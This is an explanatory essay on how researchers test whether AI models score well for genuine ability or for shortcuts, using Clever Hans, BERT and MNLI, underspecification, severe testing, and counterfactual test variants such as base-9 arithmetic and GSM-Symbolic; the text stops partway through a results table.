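# Testing whether AI models perform well for the right reasons

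## What a high score leaves unexplained

An AI model can score well on a test because it has the ability the test's designers wanted to measure, or because something else produces the same answers. Researchers who evaluate AI models try to tell these cases apart. Psychologists faced the same problem long before computers existed, and the standard example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that appeared to do arithmetic.

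Hans's owner, a former mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, had spent four years giving the horse something like primary-school lessons. Hans answered by tapping a forefoot. He appeared to add, divide, read, spell, give dates and recognise musical notes, and he did it for strangers when von Osten was away. On 12 September 1904 thirteen men, among them a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, signed a report on him, which is reprinted in Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1907). The signatories had found no deliberate signals from the questioner, and they also ruled out unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". They took no position on whether Hans could think, and they asked for a proper investigation. Later accounts often overstate this and say that they declared the horse's abilities genuine. Stumpf complained afterwards that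 many people had misread them.

Oskar Pfungst, who worked at Stumpf's institute, conducted that investigation in the autumn of 1904. He varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether the horse could see the questioner. With number cards, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew what was on the card, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the two men repeated the problems knowing both numbers, he got 29 of 31. Pfungst then used blinders to control whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not.

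Pfungst needed large blinders to test whether Hans relied on sight. With a smaller pair, he could not tell in 39 of 108 trials whether the horse had peered round the edge, and Hans answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight, as von Osten did, would have concluded that Hans needed no visual help.

Hans needed to see the questioner's head move. Questioners bent forward slightly to watch his hoof, which made him start tapping, and didn't realize they were doing it. They were also unaware of the tiny upward jerk they gave when he reached the expected number, which made him stop. After Pfungst discovered these movements, he made them on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14 times.

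Hans was remarkably good at reading posture, which gave the same results as arithmetic whenever the questioner knew the answer. His performance (his share of correct answers) was excellent, but the mechanism (the process that produced the answers) was not the one his audiences supposed. Machine-learning researchers have since used his name for models with the same defect, as in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019).

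### How a model is trained and scored

Most current AI models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output by doing arithmetic with a large collection of numbers called weights. The weights start out random. In an example from the computer scientist Stratos Idreos in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, developers feed a network hundreds of medical images that contain tumours and hundreds that do not. When the output is wrong, they supply more data and adjust the weights, and the outputs slowly converge on the right ones. Developers train a large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind chatbots, in a similar way on text, and its basic task is to predict what comes next. They can then train the finished model further on a smaller, specific set of data, which is called fine-tuning.

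Developers test a model on questions they kept out of its training. A model that had only memorized the training answers would fail on these held-out questions. This safeguard is useful but limited, because held-out questions usually come from the same source as the training questions, so any accidental pattern in the training questions is likely to appear in the held-out ones too.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) studied a typical case. They fine-tuned BERT, an early Google language model, on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must output whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For instance, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". MNLI includes 9,815 held-out pairs, which its makers produced in the same way as the training pairs.

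### Four ways to get the same answer

A test might include the MNLI pair "Finally she turned back to him" and "She turned to him". The first sentence implies the second, and a model could reach that answer in at least four ways.

The model may have the ability being tested and represent who turned to whom. The sentence is still true without "finally" and "back".

Or the training data may have included this exact pair with its label, in which case the model can reproduce the label. Researchers call this contamination. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her 2025 lecture, that it seems to happen rather often. An LLM's training text is so large that keeping a published question out of it takes deliberate effort.

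The model may also combine the answers to similar questions. Perhaps its training data included the pair "At last he walked back to her" and "He walked to her", labelled as an implication, along with a few hundred similar pairs. The model can then interpolate from these to answer a question it never saw, which Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, calls approximate retrieval.

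Finally, the model may use a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the test data but is not what the test is meant to measure. In this example, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, so a model that outputs "implies" whenever that happens will get the pair right without representing who did what.

These four cases are not sharply distinct. Retrieval starts to look like ability when the examples are numerous and varied enough, and Kambhampati places approximate retrieval between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. One model can also get different items right in different ways. But in all four cases the model gives the same correct answer on this pair, which adds the same amount to its score.

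The difference comes out when conditions change. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small component that outputs the label. On the held-out pairs the 100 models were almost interchangeable: all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. The researchers then gave them pairs built so that word overlap points to the wrong answer. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are identical. On swaps of this kind accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the models, in other words, got every single one wrong, and nothing in their ordinary scores gave a hint of it. (The best were not very good either.)

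*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) later examined the same 100 models by joining the early layers of one to the late layers of another. Accuracy barely fell when both models came from the group that used sentence structure, or when both came from the group that relied on overlapping words. It fell much more when the models came from different groups, but only if the join was late in the network. The two groups seem to share most of their processing and differ in the final layers.

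More varied training data does not necessarily remove the problem. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), BERT's accuracy was almost perfect on held-out logic problems but dropped sharply on problems that the researchers had sampled by another method. When they trained BERT on both kinds, its accuracy was again nearly perfect. It fell once more when they slightly changed one of the sampling methods so that problems tended to have more alternative proofs.

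BERT is small and old by the standards of 2026, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often current models fail in this way. But they show that a model could score 84% on held-out items whether it used sentence structure or mostly ignored it. A higher score on the same kind of item would not by itself have been enough to determine which a given model did.

### Why people assume a human-like process

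A person's test score is usually good evidence of ability. Someone who passes an algebra exam can normally do some algebra, partly because nobody can pass by memorizing a few million solved problems. People tend to make the same inference about machines. Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that when things speak like humans and write proofs and rhymes, it is very natural to think they must have a mental model of the world like ours.

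People will credit a program with understanding on the basis of much less than a proof. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging the user's own sentences. It turned an input of the form "I am blah" into "How long have you been blah", as Smithsonian magazine quotes him, "independently of the meaning of 'blah'". By Weizenbaum's account, his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, typed in a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), from the Eliza Archaeology project, traces this account through his writings of 1967 and 1976. According to IEEE Spectrum, users still felt a sense of intimacy with the program after Weizenbaum had told them how it worked and that it understood nothing.

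This tendency is now called the Eliza effect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described it in 1995 as people's readiness to "read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols". The effect is a reason to give little weight to the impression that a system understands, but it doesn't show that the impression is always false. ELIZA could only keep a conversation going, while current models solve problems that ELIZA's users would have found hard.

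Researchers have their own version of the habit, which comes from the words they use. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) complained about "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL that programmers gave to parts of their programs. He wrote that a programmer who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND is merely begging the question and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, then seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding.

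The names of tests can work the same way. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, points to benchmarks, standard sets of test questions, with titles like the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Models outscored people on these, and headlines followed such as "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". Given the titles, the headlines were a fair summary. But the benchmarks covered only narrow versions of reading and understanding, and many of them left room for shortcuts. (Psychologists would say that they lacked construct validity: they did not measure the general ability in the title.)

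Mitchell grants that such words are only shorthand, and that engineers who say a program "reads" know what it does, but thinks the shorthand still misleads the public and can shape how experts think without their noticing. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a science journalist's July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, applies McDermott's passage to the current terms "reasoning model" and "chain of thought", the intermediate text that such a model writes before its answer. McDermott's point is that a program with a flattering name may well do what the name suggests, but somebody has to show it by other means.

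### When somebody can check the answer

Sébastien Bubeck, who works at OpenAI, makes a respectable case for not caring why models succeed. He told Quanta Magazine that he aims to speed up scientific research by building models that solve important problems, and that discussing what they can do is more productive than discussing why they can do it. In May 2026, for example, one of OpenAI's general-purpose reasoning models solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Bubeck also says that some well-known negative findings about reasoning models came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Every researcher Quanta interviewed agreed on the narrower point that such findings may not apply to the newest systems.

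Mitchell gave one of the best examples in this dispute, though she is generally on the other side. She said that AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, works by "some kind of incredibly complex statistical associations" and that nobody knows what they are, "but they seem to work". Biologists use it anyway. Idreos expects specialised models to help find cures for rare diseases without any notion of what a disease is, and is content to call that useful.

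This seems right for a single answer that people can check. A proof's validity doesn't depend on what produced it, and a program called Lean can verify proofs mechanically if mathematicians write them in its formal language. The situation also differs somewhat from that of Clever Hans, who was useless as a calculator because he needed a questioner who already knew the answer, whereas people can check a proof without having found it themselves.

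But checking an answer tests only that answer. People also use scores to decide how far to trust answers they will not or cannot check, such as a summary of documents the reader has no time to open, a ten-year forecast, or advice to a patient whose outcome nobody follows up. Mitchell had these cases in mind when she replied to the argument from usefulness. She told Quanta Magazine that one wants the right answer for the right reason "so you can trust these things", and not only in fields where verification is possible. Tal Linzen, one of the researchers behind the BERT experiment, similarly said that a system should apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not one calls that reasoning.

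Success in fields where answers can be checked may also be a poor guide to performance in other fields. Developers can automatically check whether code runs or a proof is correct, and reward a model for right answers. Kambhampati's working hypothesis, which he does not regard as settled, is that this explains much of the steady improvement in coding and mathematics, because models absorb a growing stock of verified examples without necessarily learning a general procedure for reasoning. If he is right, a model's record will look best in the fields where people least need to rely on it. Where answers cannot be checked, users can judge a model only by its record on other questions, and that record is useful only if whatever produced it also works on the new question.

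## What makes a test able to separate rival explanations

It is hard to tell from a model's past answers whether the process behind them will work on a new question, because many processes would have given the same answers. Suppose a bank wants a program to predict who will repay a loan, and it knows ten yes-or-no facts about each past borrower, which allow 1,024 combinations. Suppose also that all the homeowners among these borrowers have steady jobs and nobody else does. Half of the combinations, 512, then never appear in the records. A program that gives the right answer for the other 512 could still be following any of 2⁵¹² rules, a number with 155 digits, because each missing combination could have either answer. Some of these rules depend on the job and some on the home. All of them agree about every borrower in the records, including any the bank held back for testing, but they can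 disagree about a tenant with a steady job.

Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation. For any one missing combination, exactly half of the 2⁵¹² rules output "will repay", so if every rule were equally likely to be true, no method of guessing would beat a coin toss on the missing cases. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 generalizes this result. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) explains the theorem loosely: if the data could have come from any function, all learning algorithms do equally well on average.

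Learning algorithms succeed in practice because the world does not pick its rules at random and the algorithms aren't neutral between rules either. When an algorithm extrapolates from limited data it tends towards some functions over others, and researchers call this tendency its inductive bias. It does well when the bias happens to suit the problem. So whether a model ends up with the intended rule depends partly on its bias, and the way to find out is to look at cases where the candidate rules disagree. (Vafa and colleagues built a test on this idea, which they call an inductive bias probe.)

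### Models that score the same and behave differently

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind. Its simplest example is an epidemic forecast from a standard model with two unknowns: β, the number of people an infected person infects per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and D, the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a daily rate of about β − 1/D, so we can estimate that difference from early case counts, but not β or D separately.

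For instance, a growth rate of 0.1 per day fits both a disease with β = 0.2 and D = 10 and one with β = 1.1 and D = 1. The early curves are practically identical, but according to the model's equations, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 0.4% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues plotted two fitted curves whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude, and which curve their procedure returned depended on the starting value of D. Holding back a few early days as a test would not have separated them, since both curves fit those days too.

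The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, 50 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices during training. On held-out photographs, the 50 networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary photographs also poorly predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

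The spread in the networks' scores matters more here than the drop. Pixelated pictures are harder, but difficulty alone should have lowered the scores of 50 networks with the same training by about the same amount. A bigger network trained on far more pictures did much better on the pixelated photographs (55.5%), but its copies' scores still varied several times more on those than on ordinary photographs.

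Some of these hidden differences involve shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 versions of BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test. The researchers then tested the models on sentences about people in various professions. Each sentence contained enough information to settle whom the pronoun meant, and the researchers measured how much each model's output changed with the pronoun's gender. Across the models, the correlation between these changes and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Some models relied on occupational stereotypes much more than others, but you couldn't tell which from their accuracy on the ordinary test.

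This also happens with models other than neural networks. The same researchers built 1,000 simple linear models that predicted eye pressure from people's genes, each using a different selection from groups of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. The models did about equally well on held-out British participants. Their accuracy varied far more on participants from other backgrounds, and their ranking there was only weakly related to their ranking on the British participants (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order).

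### Why a transfer task shows more than held-out items

Held-out items share the accidental patterns of the training items, so a model can score well on them through either knowledge or a shortcut. A good score is therefore little evidence for one explanation over the other.

A transfer task, which needs the same knowledge but was not part of the model's training, can separate explanations that fit the training data equally well. The two epidemic curves above were fitted only to case counts, but they also imply how long patients stay infectious, ten days in one and one day in the other. A doctor who followed a few patients could quickly reject one of the curves, whereas another month of early case counts would not have ruled out either.

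A new task is useful only if the rival explanations predict different results on it. A BERT model that relied on overlapping words to judge whether one sentence implies another could do perfectly well on new sentence pairs, by other writers and on other subjects, as long as overlap and implication went together in those pairs too. A tester therefore needs some idea of how else the model might be getting its answers.

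Psychologists treat the same problem as a question of construct validity. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as the ability to reason by analogy, so a test gives only indirect evidence of it. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines*, Mitchell explains that a benchmark for analogical reasoning has construct validity to the extent that scores on it predict the general ability. Held-out items can't establish this, because they show only that a model's score on one part of the benchmark predicts its score on another. Mitchell adds that a test that is reasonably valid for people may not be valid for machines, so evidence that an exam predicts how human doctors will perform doesn't show that it predicts how a program will perform.

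### Tests that a false claim would fail

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo calls her general account of which tests provide evidence severe testing. On this account, passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false. In *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), she also gives a weaker, minimal requirement. Data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of finding the claim's flaws.

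By this standard, Clever Hans's successes with questioners who knew the answers were poor evidence that he could add. Pfungst's trials with questioners who did not know the answers were a severe test. Hans failed it, though a horse with number skills would have passed.

*On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) applies Mayo's standard to claims that deep neural networks recognise objects the way people do. These claims usually rest on the networks matching human accuracy or predicting human data better than other models do. Bowers and colleagues argue that such agreement is to be expected whether or not a network works like a person, because an opaque model with very many parameters can solve one task in several ways. In their view, much of this literature fails even the minimal requirement.

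Mayo describes an experiment of theirs that does better. People and networks both learned to sort objects into categories from labelled examples, without being told that the category depended on how an object's parts were arranged. The researchers then kept an object's parts but rearranged them, so that a part that had been above another was now below it. People put the changed object in a different category, but the networks kept it in the same one. The networks had apparently used only the parts, which were enough to get the training examples right.

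This is good evidence that those networks did not categorise objects as people do. It is weak evidence about later networks, which might pass, and it does not rule out a network learning such relations.

Bowers and colleagues think researchers run few experiments of this kind because journals don't reward them. They report that reviewers and editors often call a falsifying result insufficient and ask for a "solution", meaning a model that does resemble people. In a comment on Mayo's post, Bowers adds that a set of tests his group built for this purpose was rejected three times by machine-learning conferences. One reviewer complained that it was still unclear how to improve the models. This is one side's account of its own rejections, but the reviewer's complaint is about engineering and has no bearing on whether the networks resemble people.

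### An example with numbers

Bayes' rule makes it possible to say how much a test result should change somebody's mind. The rule is

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if the model has the knowledge ÷ probability of the result if it uses a shortcut).

The following figures are invented for illustration. An observer initially thinks a model is equally likely to have the knowledge or to rely on a shortcut, and for simplicity ignores other possibilities.

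| Test | Chance of a pass with knowledge | Chance of a pass with the shortcut | Belief in knowledge after a pass | Belief in knowledge after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out item | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% | 33% |
| Transfer task | 0.80 | 0.10 | 89% | 18% |
| Transfer task with an extra difficulty | 0.40 | 0.10 | 80% | 40% |

If the model answers the held-out item correctly, the odds that it has the knowledge are multiplied by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises belief from 50% to 51%. If it passes the transfer task, the odds are multiplied by 8. The transfer task provides stronger evidence because a model using the shortcut would rarely pass it, even though a model with the knowledge is also less likely to pass it than to answer the held-out item correctly.

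A thousand held-out items, each weak evidence on its own, would together separate knowledge from a shortcut only if the observer knew what score each leads to on such items, say 95% for knowledge and 90% for the shortcut. In practice nobody knows this. A clumsy model with the knowledge may well score 90%, and a good shortcut may score 95%. The extra items then only give a more precise measurement of a score that either explanation could account for.

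The last row of the table assumes that the transfer task also requires the model to read a grid from an image, and that a model with the right knowledge misreads the grid half the time. That model's chance of passing falls from 0.80 to 0.40, while the chance for a model using the shortcut stays at 0.10. A pass is still strong evidence of knowledge, but a failure now lowers the probability that the model has the knowledge only from 50% to 40%. Researchers call this kind of extra difficulty an auxiliary demand, and it weakens the evidence from a failure much more than the evidence from a pass.

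### When a model has the ability and still fails

Cognitive scientists have long separated a system's competence, the knowledge or ability it has, from its performance on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. For example, a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare humans with machines have mostly applied the distinction to machines' successes and not to their failures. They readily accept that a machine may succeed without the relevant ability, but they assume that a machine that fails lacks it.

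Psychologists who study infants learned not to treat a failure as proof that an ability is missing. Babies drop their favourite toys, which could mean that they know nothing about gravity or just that they have poor control of their hands. When researchers instead showed them puppet shows in which an object rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, the babies looked longer at the floating one. Sometimes the failure persists after the obstacle is removed. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim picked up some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. His failure is better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their failure to speak, because the vocal tract can't explain it.

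Firestone recommends treating machines the same way, and describes cases in which doing so changed the result:

- Small alterations to a photograph, too faint for people to notice, can make a network label a cat as a dog. Researchers required the alteration to work on networks that received the picture through a model of the human retina. The altered cats then looked doglike to people too, who tended to call them dogs when they saw them briefly.
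- Networks confidently labelled some meaningless patterns as familiar objects such as a crossword puzzle. But the networks had to pick from a fixed list of labels. When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from the same labels, people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
- People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a certain size, when their accuracy collapses. Networks seemed to decline gradually instead. However, the researchers had selected the patches for people. With patches selected for networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed in the same way.

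None of these cases makes the networks human-like in general. In the second, for example, agreement above chance still allows plenty of disagreement. Firestone also describes a difference between people and networks that his approach does not explain away. Nine image-recognition networks learned to judge whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but scored at or near chance on whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. The networks chose between the same two labels as people did, and low visual acuity could not explain the gap, so he concludes that the difference was probably deep for networks of that type.

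### What small language models could not show

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured the effect of such demands directly. They tested 13 openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, none of which had been further trained to answer questions helpfully.

For grammar, Hu and Frank used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In one method, they asked the model to answer 1 or 2 to indicate which sentence was more grammatically correct. In the other, they measured the probability the model gave to each sentence and counted it as correct if the grammatical one was more probable. Both methods test the same knowledge, but the first also requires the model to interpret a question about sentences and match its answer to a number. They made a similar comparison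 for predicting the last word of a passage. For two kinds of reasoning problem, they compared having the model write an answer with using its probabilities to choose among given answers.

The less demanding method generally gave better results, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. The relation between size and gap was statistically significant for analogies, grammar and word prediction, but not for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The Pythia models mostly didn't show this relation. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training, on analogies and word prediction, and found that the less demanding method revealed progress earlier.

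The grammar results are the most convincing. A model that knew nothing would score about 50% by either method, so a higher score from the probabilities suggests knowledge that asking the question did not reveal. The comparison between writing and choosing an answer is harder to interpret. A model that doesn't know the answer can still choose correctly by luck but will hardly ever write the right answer that way, so some gap would appear even without any hidden ability.

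Hu and Frank stress that a test with fewer demands is purer but not necessarily easier. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but handling them is part of arithmetic. Presenting the same sums as stories adds a demand unrelated to arithmetic. If large models cope better with questions about sentences, as Hu and Frank's finding about size suggests, then confusion about the question is a less plausible explanation when a large model fails.

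Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers too often treat failure as proof that a language model lacks an ability. Besides task demands of the kind Hu and Frank studied, they describe two other reasons a model can fail despite having the ability.

A model that is able to solve a problem may still get it wrong because it does too little computation before answering. An experimental model that could repeat its internal processing had to complete a sentence about somebody who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", which is wrong, and after more it favoured "glow sticks", with the same weights throughout. Interference inside the network can also cause errors. Small networks trained on a form of clock arithmetic can develop a general method but still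 make mistakes on new problems because answers they memorized earlier continue to affect the output. Later in training the memorized answers fade and accuracy rises.

Comparisons with people can go wrong for similar reasons. In one study, people beat language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen repeated the comparison with a few examples in the models' input, the models did as well as people or better. The examples may have only clarified the task, or they may also have taught the models something about it, and the same is true of the people's practice.

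Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a model's ability just because it works differently from people. If a network has learned a method of addition that works for new numbers, it can add, even if no person adds that way. This seems right, and it doesn't conflict with the experiment on parts and arrangements. Differences in method mattered there because the experiment tested whether networks categorise objects as people do. Whether a model can do something at all depends mainly on how far its method extends to new cases.

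Format failures can be especially misleading. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether someone can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. A model that hasn't been trained to answer questions may not respond in the required format, even though the probabilities it gives to the possible continuations show that it can track the belief.

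### Can a sceptic always ask for another test?

If the mere possibility of a shortcut were enough to dismiss a model's success, no result could count as evidence of an ability, because one is always possible. However many tests a model has passed, some rules match the intended one on all of them and differ elsewhere. The same is true of a schoolchild who has passed every arithmetic test, but nobody concludes that the child can't add.

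The standard can also rise too high. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines or animals against an inflated idea of what people can do. For example, a critic who demands that a model never make a careless mistake in a long calculation is asking for something few people could do.

The best answer is to require sceptics to name the rival mechanism before the test and predict what result it would produce. The 0.10 in the example came from such a prediction. A sceptic who says only that there may be "some shortcut" has given no reason to think it would fail the transfer task, so nobody can work out how strongly a pass counts against it. If the shortcut would also pass with probability 0.80, the test cannot separate the two explanations, and the sceptic should say so before seeing the result. Naming a mechanism afterwards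 is too easy, because people can nearly always find one that fits.

The same rule should apply to those who defend a model. When they blame a failure on the format, the wording or the lack of time, their explanation deserves weight if they can reduce the supposed obstacle, keep the knowledge the task needs the same, and get a better result, which is roughly what Lampinen did.

Mitchell's essay recounts a good example from research on infants. In 2007 researchers reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill in the helping scenes, and suggested that babies just liked the bouncing. This was a proper rival explanation because it predicted that the preference would follow the bounce if researchers moved it. When the group moved the bounce to the scenes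 with the unhelpful puppet, babies preferred that puppet. When the climber bounced in both kinds of scene, the babies split evenly. One of the original researchers replied in 2015 that the new scenes had made it harder to see what the climber was trying to do, and supported this with further experiments. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

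The dispute lasted 17 years, and a large repetition of the first experiment did the most to settle it. Naming a rival explanation didn't end the argument quickly, but it meant that each objection came with a prediction that could have turned out wrong, which a general suspicion doesn't provide.

One weakness of the rule is that people can only name the rival explanations they have thought of. Pfungst avoided this problem with the horse Clever Hans by using questioners who didn't know the answer. They could not give it away by any signal, so he did not need to guess whether the horse was relying on a nod, a breath or a change of voice. A tester can do the same with a model by naming a source of help, such as the wording of familiar questions, and setting a task where that source is no use.

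## Altered versions of familiar test questions

The easiest way to keep a model from benefiting from familiar questions is to edit them. A tester picks questions that the model answers well, changes something that shouldn't matter to anyone with the skill being tested, and compares the scores on the two versions. A steady score suggests that the model wasn't relying on whatever changed. A lower score is harder to interpret, because the new version may be more difficult. To check for this, testers usually give both versions to people as well, or make a second alteration that adds as much difficulty but keeps whatever they suspect the model relies on.

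Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, altered 18 puzzles in which the solver reads a story and decides which of two others is the better analogy to it. The correct story often matched the first one sentence by sentence, so they rewrote the correct story to remove the resemblance. The score of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell from 86% to 72%. People's scores also fell, from 78% to 70%. With only 18 puzzles, the difference between those drops could easily be luck, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 relied on the resemblance more than people did. Changing the order of the answers gave a clearer result. GPT-4 got all 18 right when the correct story came first and 13 when it came second, while people scored 78% either way.

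### Four kinds of alteration

A school test might include the question "Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. How many kiwis does he have?" A tester could alter it in several ways, each removing a different kind of help.

- Rewording changes the sentences and leaves the answer at 102. A model that had memorized the text would lose its advantage.
- New names or numbers keep the method the same. With new numbers, a model can no longer repeat a memorized answer.
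- An irrelevant addition, such as "five of the kiwis were smaller than average", also leaves the answer at 102. It catches a model that turns every number it meets into a step of the calculation.
- A counterfactual task changes an assumption that the question takes for granted, for instance that the numbers are in base 10. In base 9 the answer is 113.

The usual routine gives wrong answers, even when followed correctly, only on the counterfactual version. That version can therefore reveal a method that works only under the usual assumption, but it is also the most likely to make the question harder.

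### Base-9 sums and a rearranged chessboard

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built counterfactual versions of 11 tasks. They describe a task as a function f_w that turns an input x into an output y under conditions w. They changed the conditions, whereas ordinary tests change only the inputs. A model with a general method should do about equally well under the original and changed conditions if both are equally hard.

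Base 9 has no digit 9, so carrying starts at nine instead of ten. Anyone who can add in base 10 already knows the other steps. To add 44 and 58, one adds 4 and 8, which makes twelve, or one nine and three units, so one writes 3 and carries 1. Then 4 + 5 + 1 makes ten, or one nine and one unit, so the total is 113.

For chess, the researchers asked the models whether a four-move opening was legal, first on a normal board and then on one where the knights and bishops had swapped places. Half the openings were legal, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

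A model might fail such a task just because it ignored the new condition. Wu and colleagues therefore added comprehension checks, easy questions whose answers depend on that condition. For arithmetic, they asked what number comes after a given one (in base 9, 10 follows 8), and for chess, they asked where the knights and bishops start. The table gives some of GPT-4's scores when they prompted it to work step by step.

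| Task | Changed condition | Usual version | Changed version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Judging chess openings | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Working out what a program does | List positions counted from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
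| Locating objects from compass directions | Compass turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |

GPT-4 could evidently understand the new conditions but often failed to apply them. On the swapped chessboard, it did only slightly better than random guessing.

The changed versions may simply have been harder. Wu and colleagues admit that nobody can match difficulty exactly. Sums in base 9, for instance, have slightly more digits on average than sums in base 10. But GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, both well above its 38.6% in base 9. Base 8 is no easier than base 9 in principle, though it is much more common in writing about computers. This pattern is better evidence than the drop itself that familiarity affected the scores, because difficulty alone doesn't explain it.

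GPT-4 may still have had some general method despite these results. When Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples in the prompt, its base-9 score rose to 88.4%. Either the examples brought out an ability that the instruction alone had not, or GPT-4 learned part of the method from them. Wu and colleagues also found that scores on the usual and changed versions mostly rose and fell together across models and levels of difficulty. They conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model, which seems fair because scores fell a long way on the changed versions but mostly stayed above chance.

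One weakness is that they tested no people. They suppose that people might do worse under unfamiliar conditions when short of time but could manage with enough of it. (Anyone who has just tried the sum above will probably agree about the time.)

A small drop in score can also be misleading if the model had little ability to begin with. PaLM-2, a Google model of the same period, scored 48.5% on normal chess openings and 51.2% on the altered ones, both about what guessing would produce.

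### School mathematics with new numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made milder changes to GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems. They turned 100 of its test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, added conditions to keep the answers sensible (no fractions of a person, for instance), and generated 50 versions of each. They also wrote problems with one or two extra clauses, and a set with irrelevant details added. They tested 25 models, including OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. The table shows five of the 25.

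| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
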